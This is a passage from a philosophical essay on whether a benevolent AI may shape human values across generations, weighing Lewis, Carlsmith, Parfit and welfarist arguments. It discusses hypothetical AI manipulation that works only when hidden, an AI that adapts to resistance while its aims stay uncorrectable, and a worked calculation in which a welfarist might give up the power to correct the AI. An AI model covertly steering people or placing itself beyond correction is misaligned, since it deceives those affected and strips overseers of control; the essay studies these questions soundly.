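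### A generation that designs its successors

C. S. Lewis worried about people who could not object because somebody had designed them not to. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others. Contraception, for example, gives the living power over everyone who might have been born. If one generation could give its descendants any values, everyone born later would be weaker, even if they had excellent machines, because someone else would have decided how they would use those machines.

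Lewis called the designers "Conditioners" and compared them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Earlier teachers were more like old birds teaching young ones to fly, since they passed on standards that they themselves had to live by. Lewis thought the people the Conditioners made would be artefacts even if they were happy and the Conditioners were not cruel.

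Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, shares some of Lewis's concern but finds much of the reasoning faulty.

| Lewis's step | Carlsmith's reply |
|---|---|
| People whose values others have chosen are less free | Someone created to love joy still thinks and chooses for himself. A cage or a threat would make him unfree, but a history does not |
| Only an objective moral law, binding teacher and pupil alike, separates teaching from conditioning | If no such law exists, every parent is a conditioner. If one does exist, it need not permit brainwashing people into following it |
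| Designers who treat values as raw material have nothing to guide them but impulse | People who see values as part of nature can still love joy and beauty, and can decide what to pass on by what they love |
| Designing later people's values is therefore tyranny | It can be, depending on how it is done |

Carlsmith also objects that showing life would be terrible without an objective moral law does not show that there is one, as Lewis's method requires. In *The Invention of Man*, Jordan (2008) likewise treats Lewis's concerns as open questions, including which principles should guide people who can modify their own minds.

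Carlsmith does not offer a complete theory of acceptable influence, but he thinks it matters whether people have consented, understand what they are getting into, and are free to refuse. The method matters too. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by directly adjusting his neurons.

Carlsmith makes an exception for defending others. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a drugged dart that would make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks this is permissible, since it would be permissible to kill him. He doesn't think it would be permissible to use a similar dart on a law-abiding neighbour who loves stacking paperclips. The same distinction separates the cases of Luck's war and Ines's calm.

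Carlsmith's reply about freedom is convincing for one person considered alone, but less so for the relationship between the designer and everyone who comes later. He acknowledges this with the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. No one coerces the copies, but something has still gone badly wrong. Lewis's Conditioners would at least die, whereas a steering AI could keep watching how each generation turned out and adjust the next.

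Lewis's picture of the birds also raises a difficulty for a benevolent AI. The old bird can itself fly, but an AI that teaches people how to bear illness or live without children does not lead the life it teaches. Even if it knew a great deal about that life and cared sincerely about its pupils, it could not find out that a lesson was wrong by having to live with it, as a mother can.

### Parents and schools do it too

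The obvious reply to all these objections is that people have always shaped each other's values. Parents start before a child can speak, and schools and states continue without asking the child's permission. If clumsy and sometimes selfish people may do this, it seems odd to forbid a wise and kind AI from doing it better.

When people call some posthuman future horrifying, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether they are against anything ever changing, according to *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*. The essay responds that a safeguard against the worst futures would need great power, but also enough judgement to allow interesting things that nobody has thought of yet. An AI that froze people's values would also be shaping them.

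Critics therefore need to identify a difference between the AI and a parent. Scale is the most obvious one, but it does little by itself to explain why the AI's influence would be wrong. A national curriculum also reaches almost every child, and a teacher who manipulates a single pupil still wrongs her. Scale matters mainly because mistakes are harder to notice when everyone is under the same influence. When one family teaches its children something foolish, people can compare them with the children next door.

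The difficulty of reversing the change also isn't enough to make it wrong. Nobody can undo learning a first language, and few people would want to restore the public's old taste for hangings. Irreversible shaping is worrying if the shaper might be mistaken, and even a benevolent AI might be, but so might parents.

A more promising difference is that children usually learn values from many people who disagree. A child hears one thing from her father and another from her grandmother, and sees that her best friend's family does things differently. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a similar contrast between art, which people can ignore or answer with art of their own, and being locked in a room with propaganda tapes playing all day. People already worry about loving parents who let their child meet nobody else. An AI could imitate variety by giving her a strict tutor and a rebellious one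 who both lead her to the same values, so the other influences on her would have to be independent of the AI.

Human teaching isn't always open, and openness alone doesn't excuse it. Parents tell their children about Father Christmas, and China's government openly said that its new textbooks were meant to change students' views. But openness suggests a useful test, which is whether a method would still work if the people affected understood it. A teacher can tell pupils that she has them argue the other side to make them fairer, and the exercise works just as well. If the AI told Josef that it sounds warmer after his quiet days to make him want more of them, the warmth would probably lose its effect.

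The most important difference may be whether people can also change whoever is shaping their values. Children change their parents, sometimes a great deal, and voters can replace a government that runs bad schools. Carlsmith describes people as both clay and potters to each other. An AI that steers human values would learn from people too, but perhaps only how to influence them more effectively, without ever reconsidering the values it promotes.

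A shaper of values that adapts to people's resistance, while they cannot change its aims, has an advantage that no parent or book has. Confucius still influences millions of people who cannot change his mind, but he cannot notice that a reader is resisting and try something else. Totalitarian states have come closest to having this advantage, and they are a poor precedent for defending the AI.

The parity objection therefore succeeds against anyone who condemns all shaping of values, or who relies on scale or irreversibility alone. It does not justify shaping by an AI that has no independent rivals and that nobody can change. If a benevolent AI had rivals and accepted correction, critics would find it much harder to explain why it should not shape values as a good school does.

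### People who would not otherwise exist

Even if the AI's shaping is objectionable, it may be hard to find anyone in later generations whom it has wronged. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the reason, now called the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had somebody else. Parfit asked how many people could claim that they would have been born even if railways and cars had never been invented. An AI that changed whom people met and when they had children would also change who existed several generations later.

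Suppose the great-grandniece, Mara, is calm, dependent on the AI and glad to be alive. Without the AI, she would never have been born, so its influence on her ancestors has not made her worse off. If an act can wrong only the people it makes worse off, that influence did not wrong Mara.

Carlsmith uses this point against Lewis. He argues that creating a person who loves joy, instead of a different person who loves paperclips, is unlike breaking into the paperclip-lover's house at night and altering her brain. In the first case, the paperclip-lover never exists, so nobody overrides her values, and the person who does exist is happy to exist.

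But the non-identity problem applies only to the choice of who is born. Once Mara exists, different teachers could raise her differently. If the AI leaves her unable to manage without it, and another teacher would not have, it has made her worse off. The non-identity problem is therefore a better defense for an AI that breeds people for calm than for one that teaches them to be calm, though most people would instinctively excuse the teaching more readily.

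If Mara complained about her upbringing, she would have to say that it closed off ways of living she might later have chosen. She could not say that it overrode her values, because a young child has few settled values to override. Carlsmith describes a child as something between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, and somebody has to do part of the forming.

Creating people on certain terms may also wrong them, even if they are glad to exist. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for a large payment, to conceive a child and hand it over to a slaveholder. The child's life is worth living, and without the agreement he would never have existed. Most people still think that the adults have wronged him. Mara is much better off than this child, since she lives in comfort and does not have to work. But if part of the wrong is that he has a master at all, as republicans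 believe, creating her to live under an AI she cannot contest might wrong her too.

Parfit himself answered that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have worse lives than the others would have had. This principle may even count in the AI's favour, because Mara's generation could be much happier than the people who would otherwise have lived. If the number of people changes, the judgment also depends on the views on extinction that divide Benatar from Sidgwick.

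### The case for shaping

Welfarists hold that what matters morally is how well lives go for the people living them. From this they can argue that a benevolent AI should shape people's values, and that it would be wrong to hold back:

1. What matters is how well people's lives go.
2. Many of the values people now hold make lives go badly.
3. The AI can change those values so that lives go much better.

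Therefore it should change them.

Anyone who rejects value shaping for the sake of freedom has to accept the deaths and suffering it could prevent. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, and the World Health Organization estimated 727,000 suicides. If gentler values, with less concern for honour and status, halved both figures, about 590,000 fewer people would die from these causes each year, or 59 million over a century at constant rates. Many more people survive but suffer from envy, shame or a neighbour's contempt.

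No one chose people's present values for their benefit either. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, probably including jealousy and a desire for revenge. Nature also produced smallpox and dementia, and Carlsmith, who is no simple welfarist, denies that leaving future values to unguided nature is automatically better.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this kind of dispute. If it would be bad to make people calmer, we should ask whether it would be good to make them angrier. Someone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present amount of anger is best. They might say that any change is risky, but that is a reason to make changes carefully, which a benevolent AI could do.

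Welfarists who judge a life by how it feels can also avoid the problem in the scoring example, where the shaped life and the independent life each scored higher by the values the person held in that life. They would compare how happy she was in each life and ignore what she thought of the other.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard objection to judging lives by feeling alone. The machine would give people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, but many say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things as well as feel them. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, nearly half said they would stay. This weakens the objection, because some of the reluctance to plug in may be attachment to the life people already have. People under the steering AI would also have real friends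 and real gardens, unlike those in the machine. The objection is strongest against versions of the scenario in which people do very little for themselves.

Carlsmith's deeper objection is that utilitarianism, the best-known welfarist theory, explains well why we should care about people as beings who can suffer, but less well why we should respect them as agents. In its simplest form, it makes no moral distinction between creating a person who loves joy and forcibly rewiring one who loves paperclips, if the resulting happiness is about the same. Committed welfarists can accept this and reply that respect is valuable because people are miserable without it, but that reply is harder to defend if an AI can stop people from minding its absence.

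Welfarists also have to know that lives are going better. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* calls rule by results the strongest case for AI authority, but argues that it still needs an independent standard and a way to notice failure. If the AI understands human welfare better than anyone, it may be the only one able to tell whether a measure of welfare still captures what people care about, and in that case welfarists would have to rely on the AI's judgement to check that same judgement.

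An example with invented numbers shows how much this should worry a welfarist. Without shaping, lives in each of the next ten generations score 6, for a total of 60. With shaping, they score 8 if the AI is right about what makes a life go well, and 2 if it is sincerely mistaken. If nobody can correct the AI, the total is 80 if it is right and 20 if it is mistaken. Suppose that keeping it correctable lowers the score from 8 to 7.8 when it is right, but lets people undo a mistake after one generation and return to 6. The total is then 78 if the AI is right and 56 if it is mistaken.

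The correctable AI is the better choice if the chance of a mistake is greater than about 5%. Below that, a consistent welfarist should give up the power to correct it. This calculation also assumes that people can still recognise the mistake after a generation of being shaped by it. If they can't, keeping the safeguard gives up some benefit without protecting anyone.

### Conditions for permissible shaping

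None of these views rules out all value shaping, but they set different conditions for it, some of which may be impossible to meet.

| View | Would allow shaping if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Republicanism | The people affected can contest and stop it | A far more capable AI could make their control meaningless |
| Luck's optimal freedom | The AI interferes only when that is right, and otherwise leaves people as free as it can | Telling whether a given AI is like this |
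| Nussbaum's view | People keep the essentials of a human life, including a say in politics | Deciding what is essential without ignoring people who disagree |
| Lewis's view | The AI passes on moral standards that bind it too | Many people doubt that such standards exist |
| Carlsmith's view | People understand the influence, agree to it and can refuse it, and it works by an acceptable route | Young children cannot agree |
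| Welfarism | Lives go better | Knowing that they do |

Most of these views could accept some ways of shaping adults' values. Suppose Ines asks the AI to help her become slower to anger. It explains its methods, and she can stop whenever she likes. Her friends and a rival adviser can argue against the AI, and her town can shut the service down.

Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, defends a similar idea, an adviser designed around who its user aspires to become. Matthieu Queloz objected that such advisers could manipulate people where power is unequal. Lang replies that his design, if followed, should rule out interference by third parties. A republican would ask who could force the company running the adviser to follow it.

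Ines's nieces are a harder case, because they are too young to consent and somebody has to shape them. Their parents could consent for them if the parents could dismiss the AI tutor, the girls also spent time with adults who disagreed with it, and the tutor left the girls able to reject its lessons when they grew up. By the third generation, the parents would be former pupils of the tutor, so their consent would be much weaker evidence that the arrangement was acceptable.
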